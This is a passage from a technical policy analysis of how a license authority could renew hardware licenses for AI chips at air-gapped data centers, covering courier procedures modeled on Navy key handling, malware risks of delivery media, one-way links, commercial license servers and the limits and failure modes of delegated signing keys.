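If chips use counters instead of random nonces, the authority loses protection against stockpiling. An owner can then keep a year's supply of licenses on a disk, whereas random nonces limit any reserve to the allowance inside a running chip, which a power cut erases.

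One-way renewal also conflicts with Petrie's advice to build several kinds of block into each chip, so that one flaw can't defeat them all. If even a modest share of the blocks used random nonces, the chip would still need two-way renewal, because it can't compute correctly without those blocks. One proposed kind uses no cryptography, and each license answers a random challenge by revealing 50 of 10,000 secret bits. Petrie allows for about 100 such licenses over five years. Monthly renewal would use 60 of them, leaving 40 for restarts, and a chip that restarted more often would gradually reveal its secret.

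"Epoch markers" might limit license stockpiles without requiring outgoing messages. These markers, described in a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, are messages that signal to every recipient that a new period has begun, so recipients don't need their own clocks. A license authority could deliver a year of licenses at once, each usable only after the chip had received the signed marker for a particular month. The courier would then bring one small file that was the same for every chip. If the authority withheld the next marker, the remaining licenses would be unusable.

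No published chip-licensing design appears to use epoch markers in this way. The chips would need secure memory to retain the current period through a restart. Licenses for the current month would also work until they expired, so the authority would still have to wait up to a month for the chips to stop.

### What a request reveals

The authority can learn about a site even from an honest request. It can count the site's chips from the list of device IDs, and the chipmaker can probably match each ID to a model, production date and buyer. If the owner orders licenses only as chips need them, the number ordered also indicates how heavily the chips are being used. At the example site, 60,000 of the 5.8-day licenses would suggest that every chip was running all month, and 30,000 would suggest that about half the capacity was idle.

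Changes in a site's requests over time reveal more. New chip IDs suggest an expansion or repairs. Sudden requests from every chip suggest a power failure, and a surge in demand at an intelligence agency could coincide with a crisis. O'Gara and colleagues warn that computing hardware is already a major target for espionage, and that reporting mechanisms could expose government and military secrets. A spy might find it easier to steal the authority's records than to enter the site.

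Owners could hide much of this, but each method costs the authority some control.

- **Batching.** A government office could combine the requests from all its sites into one monthly file. The authority would see the total but not the size of each site or the day on which a chip restarted. If chips went missing, the authority wouldn't know where to send inspectors.
- **Pseudonymous IDs.** Chips could use random ID numbers that reveal nothing about the model or buyer. Somebody would have to keep the list that links them to the real chips, or the authority couldn't refuse licenses to stolen ones. For a classified site, that might be an agency of the host government.
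- **Fixed-size requests.** The site could ask for the same number of licenses every month, whether or not its chips were busy. With numbered licenses, this would leave the site with a growing stockpile after every quiet month. With random nonces, the owner could fill up the file with made-up numbers, and the signatures on those would be useless because no block would ever accept them.

With random nonces, the owner could in principle reveal even less. A security block checks only that the signature fits its nonce, so a request doesn't need to contain any chip's ID. The owner of the example site could shuffle all 10 million nonces from its chips and send them as a bare list, as long as the site kept a private record of which signature belonged to which block. The authority would learn only roughly how many blocks needed licenses. But it couldn't detect if the owner added the nonces of a few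 hundred smuggled chips to the list. To rule that out, it would need an attestation from each chip, which would include the identifying details that the owner wanted to keep secret.

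## Carrying licenses into the site by hand

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for delivering chip licenses to an air-gapped site. The procedure below combines ordinary practice at classified sites with Petrie's 2024 design, which is the simplest for a courier because nothing has to leave the site. It supplies the example site with six 5.8-day licenses per chip every 30 days.

1. The authority checks the site's list of device IDs and signs 60,000 licenses, about 12 megabytes in all. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends keeping signing keys in certified hardware security modules, which can use a key without revealing it, and using different keys for different batches of chips.
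2. Two employees write the file to two identical write-once discs and seal them in numbered, tamper-evident bags. By a separate route, they send the site the bag numbers and a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
3. A courier takes the discs to the site, where a named custodian signs for them.
4. The custodian and a witness inspect the bags and open one disc on a standalone computer. The computer scans the disc for malware, compares the hash and checks every signature against the authority's public key.
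5. The same computer copies the valid licenses, and nothing else, to a new disc. Staff carry this disc to the computer that manages the cluster.
6. The management computer gives each chip its licenses, and the chip checks the signatures again.
7. The courier leaves with a signed paper receipt. It confirms that the discs arrived, but not that any chip has used a license.
8. Two people destroy all three discs inside the site and sign a record of it.

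The authority needs very little of this for its own protection, because the chips reject forged licenses however they arrive. The bags, the witness and the scan mostly protect the site from whatever else might be on the discs. If the authority has sent the wrong file, checking the signatures in step 4 also lets the staff find out while the courier is still there.

### How military keys reach isolated sites

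The US military's delivery of encryption keys is the closest working precedent for delivering chip licenses. Military ships, bases and classified buildings regularly need new keys, and couriers carry some of them. The military calls this work communications security, or COMSEC.

The National Security Agency (NSA) produces most of the keys. According to *EKMS-1E* (2017), the US Navy's key-management manual, a joint distribution facility ships keys for future use to a military courier station. From there the keys go to a COMSEC account, an office that holds keys for the units it serves. These units get electronic keys only through an account, never directly from the NSA. The units often load the keys into their encryption equipment with a handheld fill device, such as the Simple Key Loader.

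The Navy makes specific people responsible at each stage. Under the Naval Communications Security Material System's *COMSEC Management for Commanding Officers Handbook* (2015), the commanding officer appoints an account manager and at least one alternate in writing. To collect a delivery of keys, the manager must show the courier a signed form that matches the one on file at the courier station. Account staff then have 96 hours to report that the keys have arrived. Anyone issued electronic keys on a fill device signs for them, and a supervisor reviews the device's log at least once a month. Twice a year, staff count everything the account holds, and outside auditors visit every 24 months.

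Access to Top Secret keys requires two people. The U.S. Navy stores the keys in containers with two combinations and forbids anyone from knowing both. An older Air Force instruction also sets two-person rules for all Top Secret keys.

Most keys also have dates. A key is in reserve until its period begins, effective while units may use it, and superseded afterwards. The Navy replaces monthly keys on the first of the next month, and ten-day keys on the 11th, 21st and 31st. Because units hold reserve keys, they can change keys on the right day without waiting for a courier. Within five working days of the end of the month, an account must destroy any superseded keys that it never issued, and two people sign the destruction record. If a shipment contains keys that are already superseded, staff must destroy them within 12 hours of opening it.

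The Navy documents are about a decade old, and some details will have changed as accounts move to a newer system. But Naval Information Forces still lists a central office of record for accounts under both the old and new systems. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), which reproduces a US defense security checklist from June 2026, still requires whoever holds the keys to be appointed in writing. Its companion page, *COMSEC Training* (2026), gives new custodians of primary accounts six months to complete formal training.

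### What changes when the recipient is the one under control

A license authority could copy much of this system, including the named custodians, trained alternates, signed receipts and early deliveries. It might also copy the Navy's rule that contractors can't manage an account. In a classified cloud, where the provider's staff run the chips, a government employee would then have to receive the licenses.

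Chip licenses need far less secrecy than encryption keys. Someone who steals an encryption key may be able to read secret messages, so the military has to investigate any loss and may replace the key for all its users. A stolen license is useless without the chip it names. The authority could send copies by several routes or even publish them, because each chip accepts a license number only once. The license file therefore doesn't need to be kept in a safe with two combinations, although a list of every chip at a secret site might.

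A bigger problem is that a data center owner who expects the authority to stop issuing licenses has good reason to keep any that are left over, whereas a Navy commander has good reason to destroy old keys because the unit wants its messages to stay secret. The owner could sign a destruction record and still keep a copy of the license, and requiring two signatures wouldn't help if both signers worked for the owner.

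Old military keys also lose much of their use when everyone else changes keys, because a unit still using the old one can no longer communicate. A chip's license works whether or not anyone else accepts it, and unused licenses in the 2024 design don't expire. Military-style dates would work only if the chip had a trustworthy clock or received signed monthly markers like those in the previous section.

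The Navy also relaxes its checks for units that are hard to reach. Submarines at sea don't have to compare their records with the central office's each month, and missile submarines on operations are exempt from the regular twice-yearly inventory. The Navy can wait because it trusts the crews. A license authority that made the same exception would receive no reports of license use until the vessel returned.

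Fill devices might be easier to adapt to licensing. The authority could send a sealed loader that only delivers licenses, which would avoid the risks of an ordinary USB drive. But the owner would have to connect a device that the site's staff couldn't fully inspect. If the loader went back to the authority for refilling, the site would also have to approve its release every month.

### Malware on the delivery media

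Attackers have repeatedly used removable media to get into isolated networks. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site. According to the Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying*, investigators found evidence that someone had physically planted it.

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware built for air-gapped networks, covering about 15 years. All 17 used USB drives to cross the gap, attacked Windows computers and were designed for some form of espionage. More than three quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on files that run automatically when someone connects the drive. ESET found no confirmed attack using the more exotic methods researchers have demonstrated for getting data across an air gap.

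Newer cases follow the same pattern. Kratos' *Adversaries Develop New Tactics for Breaching Air Gapped Networks* describes a campaign against isolated systems at a European government organization between May 2022 and May 2024. ESET attributed it to GoldenJackal, which had also breached a South Asian embassy in 2019. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the attackers used USB drives to reach isolated machines and stole sensitive information.

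In December 2025, the security company Zscaler discovered new tools that it attributes to a North Korean group. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, explains that one uses removable drives to carry commands into an isolated network and stolen data out. Another hides the files on a drive and replaces them with malicious shortcuts with the same names. A custodian who clicked on what looked like this month's license file could start the malware.

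The signature on a license can't stop malware on the drive from infecting the computer. It covers only the 200 or so bytes of the license, but the drive also contains a file system, other files and its own internal software. The computer has to read some of these before it can find the license and check the signature, and malware may run at that point.

A malware scan helps only if the scanner can recognize the malware. According to ESET, several of the 17 sets were in use for years before anyone exposed them. Isolated computers also don't send security companies the data those companies normally use to find new threats, so the true number is probably higher.

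The site could rely more on strict filtering. Every license has the same length and the same few fields, so the computer at the boundary can copy only records with valid signatures. Write-once discs are safer than USB drives because nobody can add files to them on the way. A boundary computer that doesn't run Windows would have stopped the attacks that ESET studied, although attackers could adapt if many sites made that change.

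Even after filtering, the signatures could carry a little hidden data. Common signature methods use a random number, which a dishonest authority could choose so that the signature contained a command of a few bytes for a compromised chip. Some methods, such as RSA with fixed padding, allow only one valid signature for each license, so they leave no room for a hidden command. Their signatures are about four times as large but still fit easily on a disc.

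None of these sources gives the chance that a particular delivery will be infected, because nobody knows how many drives enter isolated networks safely. Twelve more discs a year would add little risk at a site that already brings in software updates every week, but they would matter more at a sealed cluster that accepts almost nothing from outside.

### Why it is harder to send media out

Two-way renewal also needs a disc or drive to leave the site, which is much harder to approve. Staff can check that an incoming file contains only valid licenses, but they have to be confident that an outgoing file contains no secrets. The US government also generally treats a writable drive as classified once someone has connected it to a classified computer.

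ESET's findings support this caution. About half of the malware sets it studied could send information out but could not receive new commands. Such malware needs a drive that will later reach an outside computer. Two-way renewal would provide one every month, unlike a process in which the site destroys every incoming disc.

If an authority insists on receiving something, a site could approve short attestations more easily than the 160 megabytes of nonces that Petrie's 2025 design would produce. An attestation can have a few readable fields, such as the firmware version and the number of the last license used. A reviewer can check that each value is plausible and that the signature belongs to the chip, whereas a random nonce contains nothing to check. Attestations would not be completely safe either, because a compromised chip could hide data in the random part of its signatures.

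### One-way links, guards and typed codes

A data diode, a network link that can carry data in only one direction, can replace the courier for incoming files. In a typical design, an optical fiber has a light source at the outer end and only a sensor at the inner end, so no signal can travel back. The sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived, so it adds error-correcting data and sends everything several times.

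The example site's 12-megabyte file would take about a second to send at 100 megabits a second, so the authority could send licenses every day. If it refused to send more, the chips would stop within about a day. But under the 2024 design, daily licenses would use 1,825 eFuses per chip in five years, far more than Petrie expects a chip to have. The chips would need a better way to record used licenses before the site could benefit fully from the faster link.

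A diode doesn't filter out malware, so the site still has to check each file. It also doesn't work for chips that use random nonces, since their requests have to leave the site. A site linked by a diode to an internet-connected computer is no longer strictly air-gapped, so some operators would refuse to install one.

Some networks with different classification levels exchange data through a guard, also called a cross-domain system, which passes only data that fits strict rules. License files suit a guard well because the rules can specify their exact length, fields and signature. If licenses had already reached a Secret network, a guard could pass them up to a Top Secret one and avoid a separate courier delivery. Data going down to a less secret network is usually subject to tighter rules and often to human review, so nonces would be as hard to approve for transfer through a guard as on a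 disc.

Sites that allow no file transfers could use short codes. *No Internet?*, a product page from the licensing software company LicenseSpring, describes this method. The user copies an activation code from the isolated machine, enters it on a website using another computer, and types the response code into the isolated machine.

Typing in licenses works for a single program but not for 10,000 chips. A 64-byte signature is 103 characters long when written with 32 different letters and digits. With one license per chip, somebody would have to type more than a million characters, which would take about 86 hours at 200 characters a minute. Printed QR codes would be faster. The largest QR code holds 2,953 bytes, enough for 14 licenses of 200 bytes, so one license per chip would need 715 codes. Scanning them at five seconds each would take about an hour, or about six hours for the six smaller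 licenses per chip.

Typing would make more sense if chips used monthly markers. If the site already had a year's supply of licenses, the custodian would only have to type one signed marker of just over 100 characters each month. The authority could read the marker out over the telephone. There would be no disc or drive to infect.

Outgoing codes would still need a review, although a short code limits how much could leak at a time.

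### How companies renew licenses at isolated sites

Network-equipment makers already ask customers to carry license files across air gaps, but not all of them require customers to bring data out. F5's procedure for its Insight software repeats every 30 days, the same interval as at the example site. The outgoing report contains usage statistics, the features in use and system information, and F5 allows customers to carry it on a USB drive. Most licenses have no grace period in disconnected mode, so the customer must complete the exchange before the old license expires.

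Palo Alto Networks' *Offline Licensing for an ESXi HSF Cluster* describes a simpler process for groups of software firewalls. An administrator downloads a license file and uploads it to a management system inside the isolated network, which distributes licenses to the firewalls. The published steps don't include a regular usage report.

F5 learns every month how the customer is using the product, but a classified site would have to review and release a report each time. Palo Alto Networks' method is easier for the site and tells the company less. A chip license authority would also have to choose between getting more information and making less work for the site, and some chip owners would be less cooperative. Still, F5's procedure suggests that customers can follow a manual routine every month.

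### Lost, late and withheld deliveries

If a disc disappears on its way to the site, the authority can send another copy. The copy should contain the same licenses with the same numbers, because if the authority signed new ones, an owner could falsely report a loss and collect a second month's supply. Losing a disc after staff have used it inside a classified site is more serious, because if the disc was writable, someone may have copied secret data onto it.

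A late delivery can stop chips even when nobody has done anything wrong. The example site's six licenses last almost 35 days, so the courier could be four days late without stopping any chips, provided none had restarted. If each chip had a single 30-day license instead, all 10,000 would stop on the day the courier failed to arrive. Navy commanders can extend the use of an encryption key by up to two hours if necessary. A site manager could extend chip licenses only if the designers allowed it, and an owner whom the authority was trying to stop could also use the extra time.

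Parties other than the authority could also halt the whole site by blocking a delivery, even without access to the signing key. A courier service could suspend its visits, a government office could delay a courier's clearance, or the site's own security officer could reject a disc. People at the site might at first be unable to tell a deliberate refusal from a missed delivery. The authority could reduce the confusion by sending a signed notice whenever it decided to stop renewals. It could also send each file by two independent routes, since extra copies don't give the owner extra computing time.

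### Staff time and trips

No published figures exist for the work involved in licensing an air-gapped AI site, so the estimates below rest on assumed times. Each delivery takes 28 person-hours:

- 16 hours of travel, for two couriers who each spend a working day on the trip
- 2 hours to sign the licenses and write the discs
- 4 hours to receive and check them
- 4 hours to transfer and load the licenses
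- 2 hours for records and destruction

Reviewing and recording an outgoing file adds 10 hours. A second courier visit adds 16 hours of travel. Training, spot checks, inventories and audits modeled on the Navy's add an assumed 160 hours a year.

| Arrangement | Trips a year | Person-hours for deliveries | Total person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses go in, nothing comes out | 12 | 340 | 500 |
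| Licenses and requests change hands on one visit | 12 | 460 | 620 |
| One visit collects requests, a second brings licenses | 24 | 650 | 810 |

Even the highest total is less than half of one full-time job. The actual staffing need would probably be higher, because trained people have to be available whenever a courier arrives. The Naval Communications Security Material System requires civilian account managers and their primary alternates to hold full-time positions. A military site could give the work to staff who already manage its encryption keys, but the operator of a private cluster might have to hire and train people for it.

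The number of chips hardly affects these figures, since one disc can hold all the licenses for either the example site or El Capitan. The number of separate sites matters much more. A hundred isolated rooms with 100 chips each would need 1,200 trips a year, while the example site needs 12 for the same number of chips.

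## A license server inside the site

Between courier visits, either of two kinds of server inside the site could give licenses to the chips, but they give the site's owner very different powers. A storage server passes on licenses that the authority has already signed, but can't create new ones. An issuing server signs new licenses itself with a delegated key, a limited signing key from the authority. It can answer a chip's nonce within seconds, so the nonces never have to leave the building.

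An issuing server would end the long waits after a restart and could save courier trips. But it would put the authority's power to renew licenses in a machine the owner holds, and the authority might not learn for weeks that the owner had tampered with it. No published proposal appears to describe either machine in detail, so the procedures here combine Petrie's chip designs with methods that commercial license servers use.

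### A server that stores licenses

With the numbered licenses of Petrie's 2024 design, a storage server at the example site could work like this:

1. The owner connects an ordinary computer to the cluster's management network and loads the authority's public key and the list of 10,000 device IDs.
2. After each courier visit, the custodian copies the 60,000 checked licenses onto it.
3. When a chip restarts or runs out of allowance, it sends its device ID and the number of the last license it used. The server returns the next one.
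4. The server records the time, the chip and the license number.
5. Staff compare the remaining stock with expected use and tell the authority if they need more.
6. The server has no authority of its own that could expire. It hands out licenses until none are left.

The license server holds no secret key. If somebody copies it, each license still works only once and on only one chip. Staff can therefore keep as many backups as they like, and they should, because a failed disk could otherwise stop the whole site. The server's log gives the authority only weak evidence, because the owner runs the server and could edit the log.

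A storage server can't help chips that use random nonces, because nobody can sign their licenses in advance.

### A server that signs licenses

A chip needs a way to verify that the issuing server is authorized to sign licenses. Usually, the authority signs a certificate, a short statement that contains the server's public key and specifies what the key may be used for. The chip checks the certificate's signature with the authority's public key, then checks the license's signature with the server's public key.

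1. The authority generates the server's key inside a hardware security module and signs the certificate.
2. Couriers deliver the module in a sealed case, and the site's staff connect it to the management network. The authority has loaded a quota, for example enough for every chip to run for 45 days. For 10,000 chips, this is 450,000 chip-days.
3. A chip sends a nonce and an attestation of its identity. The server checks the attestation, subtracts the allowance from its quota and only then signs the license. If it signed first, a power cut at the wrong moment could give away a free license.
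4. The module keeps a running total of what it has issued, plus a fingerprint of the log. Each new fingerprint also covers the previous one, so the authority could detect a deleted entry.
5. At the next visit, the module produces a signed statement of its total. The authority answers with a signed top-up for that particular total, which the module accepts once.
6. When the quota runs out or the certificate expires, the module stops signing. The chips halt as they use up their last licenses.

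The outgoing statement is much easier for a classified site to release than a file of nonces. It contains one total and a signature, so a reviewer can read it and staff could copy it out by hand. It still reveals roughly how much computing the site has done.

To fit this to Petrie's 2025 design, every security block would have to check two signatures and hold the server's public key in memory while doing so. The alternative is to give the server the private key that matches the blocks' hardwired public key, which is far riskier. Even if each batch of chips had its own key, as Petrie recommends, one batch might go to dozens of sites, and the server's key would work on every chip in the batch.

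With a license server inside the site, restarts of such chips would no longer leave 9 to 22 percent of the example site idle. Restarting a machine with eight chips would require 8,000 signatures if each chip had 1,000 blocks, which would take less than a second at 10,000 signatures a second. After a power cut across the site, all the chips would have new licenses in about 17 minutes, compared with 30 days or more. A module ten times slower would finish in under three hours.

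Restarts would use very little of the quota. If the server issued one-day licenses, a restarting chip would lose half a day's allowance on average. At the example site's failure rates, these losses would total 345 to 960 chip-days a month, or about 0.1 to 0.3 percent of normal use.

Short licenses also help if the people at the site cooperate. The authority could ask them by telephone to switch off the server, and the chips would stop within a day. If the owner refused, the chips could keep running until the quota ran out.

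### License servers already in use

Nvidia licenses its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one graphics chip. Customers with air-gapped networks can license it in two ways. They can install a node-locked license, which is a file made for one machine's network address and resembles a numbered chip license. Or they can run a Delegated License Service (DLS), which holds a pool of licenses and lends them to machines on the local network.

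The DLS works much like an issuing server with a quota. According to Nvidia's *Integrating License Services*, an administrator creates a license server on the company's web portal, registers the on-site machine, binds the two and installs the license server. At an air-gapped site, the administrator has to carry the files across the air gap. In recent versions, the license file is valid for three years from the download date.

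Each virtual machine borrows a license when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. The default loan lasts one day, and customers can set it to between ten minutes and seven days, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. Machines try to renew well before the loan ends. In one of Nvidia's examples, a machine with a one-day loan tries every 4.8 hours, which leaves 19.2 hours to repair a broken connection.

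The on-site server can keep renewing daily loans until its own license file expires, so the short loans don't let Nvidia cut off a site within a day. If a chip license authority used the same periods, it could have to wait up to three years for a site's chips to stop working.

The DLS also lets an administrator take back borrowed licenses in bulk only five times before the quota has to be reset, which only Nvidia can do. The administrator has to download a token from Nvidia's portal and upload it to the server. An authority could refill an issuing server's quota in much the same way.

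Cisco's on-site license manager also supports air gaps. Customers without a connection must synchronize it by file transfer at least once a year, though Cisco advises against this method because one server is likely to manage many accounts. *Cisco Smart Licensing Deployment Models for Collaboration Explained*, a guide from the reseller WWT, gives Cisco's recommended interval as 30 days or less. For a connected firewall manager, Cisco's *Periodic communications with the Smart Software Manager* describes an identity certificate that lasts a year but renews every six months. An issuing server's certificate could have a similar margin between renewal and expiry, although each extra month would add to the stopping delay.

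Microsoft's Key Management Service (KMS), which activates Windows and Office on computers inside an organization, has looser limits. An administrator activates the KMS host with Microsoft over the internet or by telephone, and the host can then activate any number of computers. Each activation lasts 180 days, and the computers try to renew it every seven days. Pirates have long used imitation KMS hosts to activate unlicensed software. A chip that checked public-key signatures would reject an imitation server but accept a copy of a real one.

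#### Routine failures

Commercial license servers also fail in ordinary ways, and these failures would matter more if every AI chip at a site depended on one server. According to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026), a machine gets no license if its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes. Nvidia intends this check to catch clocks that someone has set back, but a common cause of the mismatch is a computer that failed to adjust for daylight saving time.

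If virtual machines lose power before they can return their licenses, the server counts those licenses as in use for seven days. Nvidia's *Licenses remain checked out when VMs are forcibly powered off* warns that the pool of available licenses can run out as a result. A server that issues allowances to chips would need spare quota to replace those lost in a power cut.

In one early version of the DLS, a server that had moved to a new machine couldn't renew the licenses it had issued before the move. Nvidia later fixed this fault. In *ISE smart license with CSSM on-prem (v8-202006)*, a discussion on Cisco's user forum, several administrators describe failed registrations that they traced to the server's encryption certificate. One of them had received a misleading error message about an invalid token.

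When disk space runs short, Nvidia's license server deletes its whole lease history so that it can keep lending licenses. An earlier version purged its audit events once the disk was 60 percent full, which Nvidia listed as a bug. Putting service ahead of records makes sense for a seller whose customers want their machines to work. A license authority would need the records as evidence, but if the server stopped whenever its disk filled up, a minor fault could halt 10,000 chips. Keeping the running total and the latest fingerprint inside the security module would avoid the problem, because together they take up less than 100 bytes.

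The server also needs security updates. The DLS release that Nvidia documented in October 2026 updates the database, web server and operating system to fix vulnerabilities. At an air-gapped site, somebody has to carry each update in. An issuing server for chips could contain far less software, but the authority would still sometimes need to fix it, and the owner might worry about what else an update contained.

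#### Contracts and audits

These sellers can tolerate weak enforcement because most of their customers are willing to pay. Nvidia's software lets an unlicensed virtual machine run at full capability for 20 minutes. It then slows down programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on its chips, and after 24 hours those programs stop working. For some uses, including running ordinary office applications on a physical GPU, Nvidia enforces licensing only through the user agreement. In those cases, its status command shows the product as licensed even if the customer has no license.

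The DLS depends partly on the customer's good behavior. It usually runs as a virtual machine, and whoever controls the host computer can generally copy a virtual machine or restore it to an earlier state. Nvidia also gives customers an administrator account to update some open-source components, and ends support for a server if they change those components. A company that wants technical support and a good relationship with its supplier has reasons to follow the rules, but an owner trying to run chips against an authority's wishes might not care about either.

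Commercial license servers are good evidence that local licensing can keep thousands of machines running without the internet. Like Intel On Demand, though, they offer little evidence that it can stop an owner who doesn't want to comply.

### Identifying a chip without the internet

An issuing server has to check which chip a nonce came from, or the owner could include requests from smuggled chips. Nvidia's data center chips since the H100 can already sign attestations, which a customer can verify locally or through Nvidia's online service.

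The verifier sends the chip a nonce, and the chip returns a signed report on its firmware and settings. The verifier checks that the signature is valid and covers the nonce it sent. It traces the chip's certificate back to Nvidia's root certificate and checks that Nvidia hasn't revoked any certificate in the chain. It then compares the firmware measurements with reference values that Nvidia has signed.

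A site with no internet connection can check the signature and the certificate chain with a stored copy of Nvidia's root certificate. The site needs new reference values with each driver or firmware version, but they fit on the courier's disc. Revocation is harder, because if the courier brings an up-to-date list every 30 days, a chip whose key leaks the day after a visit can still pass the check for about a month.

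Tying licenses to attestation would add another way for the site's chips to stop working. If staff installed new firmware before the server had its reference values, the server would deny licenses to every updated chip. Nvidia's customers have already faced a similar mismatch. Nvidia warned that machines with newer drivers would get no licenses from older versions of its license server.

An attestation would also have to cover the nonces themselves, to stop the owner from attaching one chip's identity to another chip's request. Petrie's 2025 design is weak here because the logic that gathers the nonces is outside the security blocks, and Petrie treats everything outside them as untrusted. If an owner took control of that logic on a genuine chip, the server might accept nonces from an unregistered one. It would then issue licenses for the wrong chip, even though the thousands of security blocks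 still worked as designed.

### Limits on a delegated key

The authority could restrict a delegated key in several ways. Restrictions that the chips enforce still hold after someone steals the key, but anyone who compromises the server can also remove restrictions that only the server enforces.

A list of device IDs is among the easiest limits for a chip to check. The authority could sign a separate certificate for each of the site's 10,000 chips, about 2 megabytes in all, and each chip would reject any certificate that didn't match its own ID. The random-nonce blocks in the 2025 design don't need an ID, so they would have nothing to compare with the certificate. For those chips, the server would have to enforce the list using attestations.

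The server has to count usage against a total quota for the site, because a single chip has no record of how much the others have used. The authority could instead set a limit for each chip. A chip with a protected counter that survives power cuts could enforce its own limit even against someone with a stolen key.

An expiry date needs a clock that the owner can't set back. Nvidia's ten-minute check works when only one clock is wrong, but the owner of an air-gapped site controls both clocks. Chips with secure memory could instead use the authority's monthly markers and refuse a certificate from an earlier month.

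If each site has its own key, a theft at one site doesn't affect the others. This requires the chips to check which site's key applies to them, through the device list or something similar.

The hardware security module protects the key from being copied. At the stricter levels of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for these modules, opening the case makes the module erase its keys. The quota counter has to be inside the module too. If it is in an ordinary database, the owner can restore an old copy and the module will sign for the same quota again.

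Chips could also require a second signature from a party independent of the operator, such as a regulator's office elsewhere on the same closed network. This co-signer could keep its own count and notice if the server's total went down. It would have to be available at all hours, though, because otherwise a chip that restarted at night would stay idle until morning.

The table shows what could still go wrong with each limit in place. A server is "copied" when someone makes a second working one, "restored" when someone returns it to an earlier state, "opened" when someone extracts the key, and "stolen" when someone takes the intact machine.

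| Limit | Copied | Restored | Opened | Stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of device IDs | Both servers can license the listed chips | A chip that the authority removed may be back on the list | The thief can license the listed chips | It still works for any listed chips that the thief also has |
| Total quota | Each copy can spend the full quota | Spent quota becomes available again | The quota no longer applies | The thief can spend what is left |
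| Expiry date | Both servers work until that date | An earlier clock setting extends the date | The date holds only if the chips can check it | The date holds only if the thief can't reset the clock |
| Separate key for each site | That site has two sources of licenses | That site regains its quota | The thief can sign licenses for that site | That site's licenses are in the thief's hands |
| Hardware security module | A backup of the key may still allow a copy | Any counter kept outside the module goes back | A skilled laboratory might prevent the key from being erased | The module still signs for anyone who has its passwords |
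| Second signature | The co-signer may approve both servers if it keeps no count | The co-signer may miss the change if it keeps no count | The thief may deceive or pressure the co-signer | The co-signer may keep approving until someone reports the theft |

Used together, these limits cover many of each other's gaps. A device list that the chips check, a counter inside a security module and a co-signer outside the building would leave an owner with few easy ways around them. They would also add more parts that could fail and stop the chips.

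#### Backups and broken servers

Petrie advises the authority to keep encrypted backups of its signing keys in several places, since destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. A backup of an issuing server lets the owner exceed the quota if it has its own counter. Nvidia lets customers link up to nine DLS machines so that another takes over if one fails, and the active machine continually updates the rest. An owner who cut the connection between two of these machines might be able to use the same quota on both.

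The authority could avoid this by giving each server its own key and its own share of the quota. With two servers, each would need 30 days' worth to supply the site alone between visits, for a total of 60 days' worth. With three, each would need only 15 days' worth, because any two could supply the site for 30 days, and the total would be 45 days' worth.

#### Finding out about a theft

The authority might not be able to cancel a stolen key even after discovering the theft. A cancellation notice has to reach the chips through the owner, who can choose not to load it from the courier's disc. The authority can refuse to renew the certificate, but this stops the chips only if they can detect that the old one has expired.

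Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. An issuing server could meet this standard with seals, a module that erases its key and inspectors who check both. But the authority learns of a broken seal only when somebody next looks at it, and by then the owner may have used the key for a month.

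### What a compromised server would yield

The worst case for the example site depends on what kind of server it has and which limits still work. The figures below are for a compromise just after a delivery and exclude any allowance already inside the chips.

| What someone has compromised | Computing available | Chips that could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage server with six licenses per chip | 347,000 chip-days, or about 35 days for the whole site | The site's own 10,000 chips |
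| Issuing server with a 45-day quota that still works | 450,000 chip-days | Listed chips, or others if nothing enforces the list |
| The same server, restored to its full quota | Another 450,000 chip-days each time | The same chips |
| Issuing server with no quota, but a list that the chips check | About 18 million chip-days over five years | The site's own 10,000 chips |
| Issuing server with neither a quota nor a list | No fixed limit | Every chip that accepts the key |

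The owner gains nothing new by compromising the storage server, because the authority had already sent the licenses stored there for the owner's chips. An outsider who broke in could delete the licenses and halt the site, but couldn't use them to run other chips.

The 45-day quota is more than slightly worse, because the owner can divide the chip-days among chips however it likes. It could use the 450,000 chip-days to run half of the site's chips for 90 days or, if it could also get around the device list, to run 1,000 smuggled chips for 450 days. A separate limit for each chip, as in numbered licenses, would prevent both.

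Even the quantities in the first two rows would allow a large training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, the stored licenses would allow 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the 45-day quota about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. As Ansari notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The example site could pass this threshold in 29 days. A quota can therefore limit how long a defiant owner keeps using the chips, but a site of this size could finish a large training run before the quota ran out.

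Without a quota, the delegated key is almost as powerful at that site as the authority's own. If the chips don't check a device list either, a stolen key could do harm far beyond the site. A thief who had the key and a million chips that accepted it could run all of those chips for as long as they lasted, and the authority would have no technical way to stop the thief.

A 180-day quota would cut courier visits from twelve a year to about two, but a compromised server could then supply 1.8 million chip-days, and the authority might have to wait six months for a defiant site to stop. An issuing server with a 45-day quota still needs a visit or a typed top-up about once a month. For chips that use random nonces, those visits or top-ups would replace the 24 trips a year otherwise needed to collect requests and return the answers promptly.

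### One server for many sites

On a closed government network, one issuing server could license the chips at every connected site. Ten sites the size of the example site would have 100,000 chips. If the chips used random nonces, with 1,000 blocks per chip, renewing them all once would take 100 million signatures, or just under three hours at 10,000 a second. Daily renewal would be practical, and the authority would have to deliver only one top-up.

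A central server could also have a security advantage over ten local ones, because a separate agency could keep it in another building and the people who run the chips wouldn't hold the key. If that agency agreed to stop the chips at one site, it could refuse their next requests, and the chips would halt within a day. This protects against a disobedient laboratory or contractor, but it wouldn't help an outside authority against the government that owns the whole network. That government might also insist on controlling the root key.

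The risk is also more concentrated. A 45-day quota for ten sites is 4.5 million chip-days, and a thief could get it by defeating only one machine. A failure of the server or the network would affect every site at once, and any chip that uses random nonces and restarted during the outage would be idle immediately.

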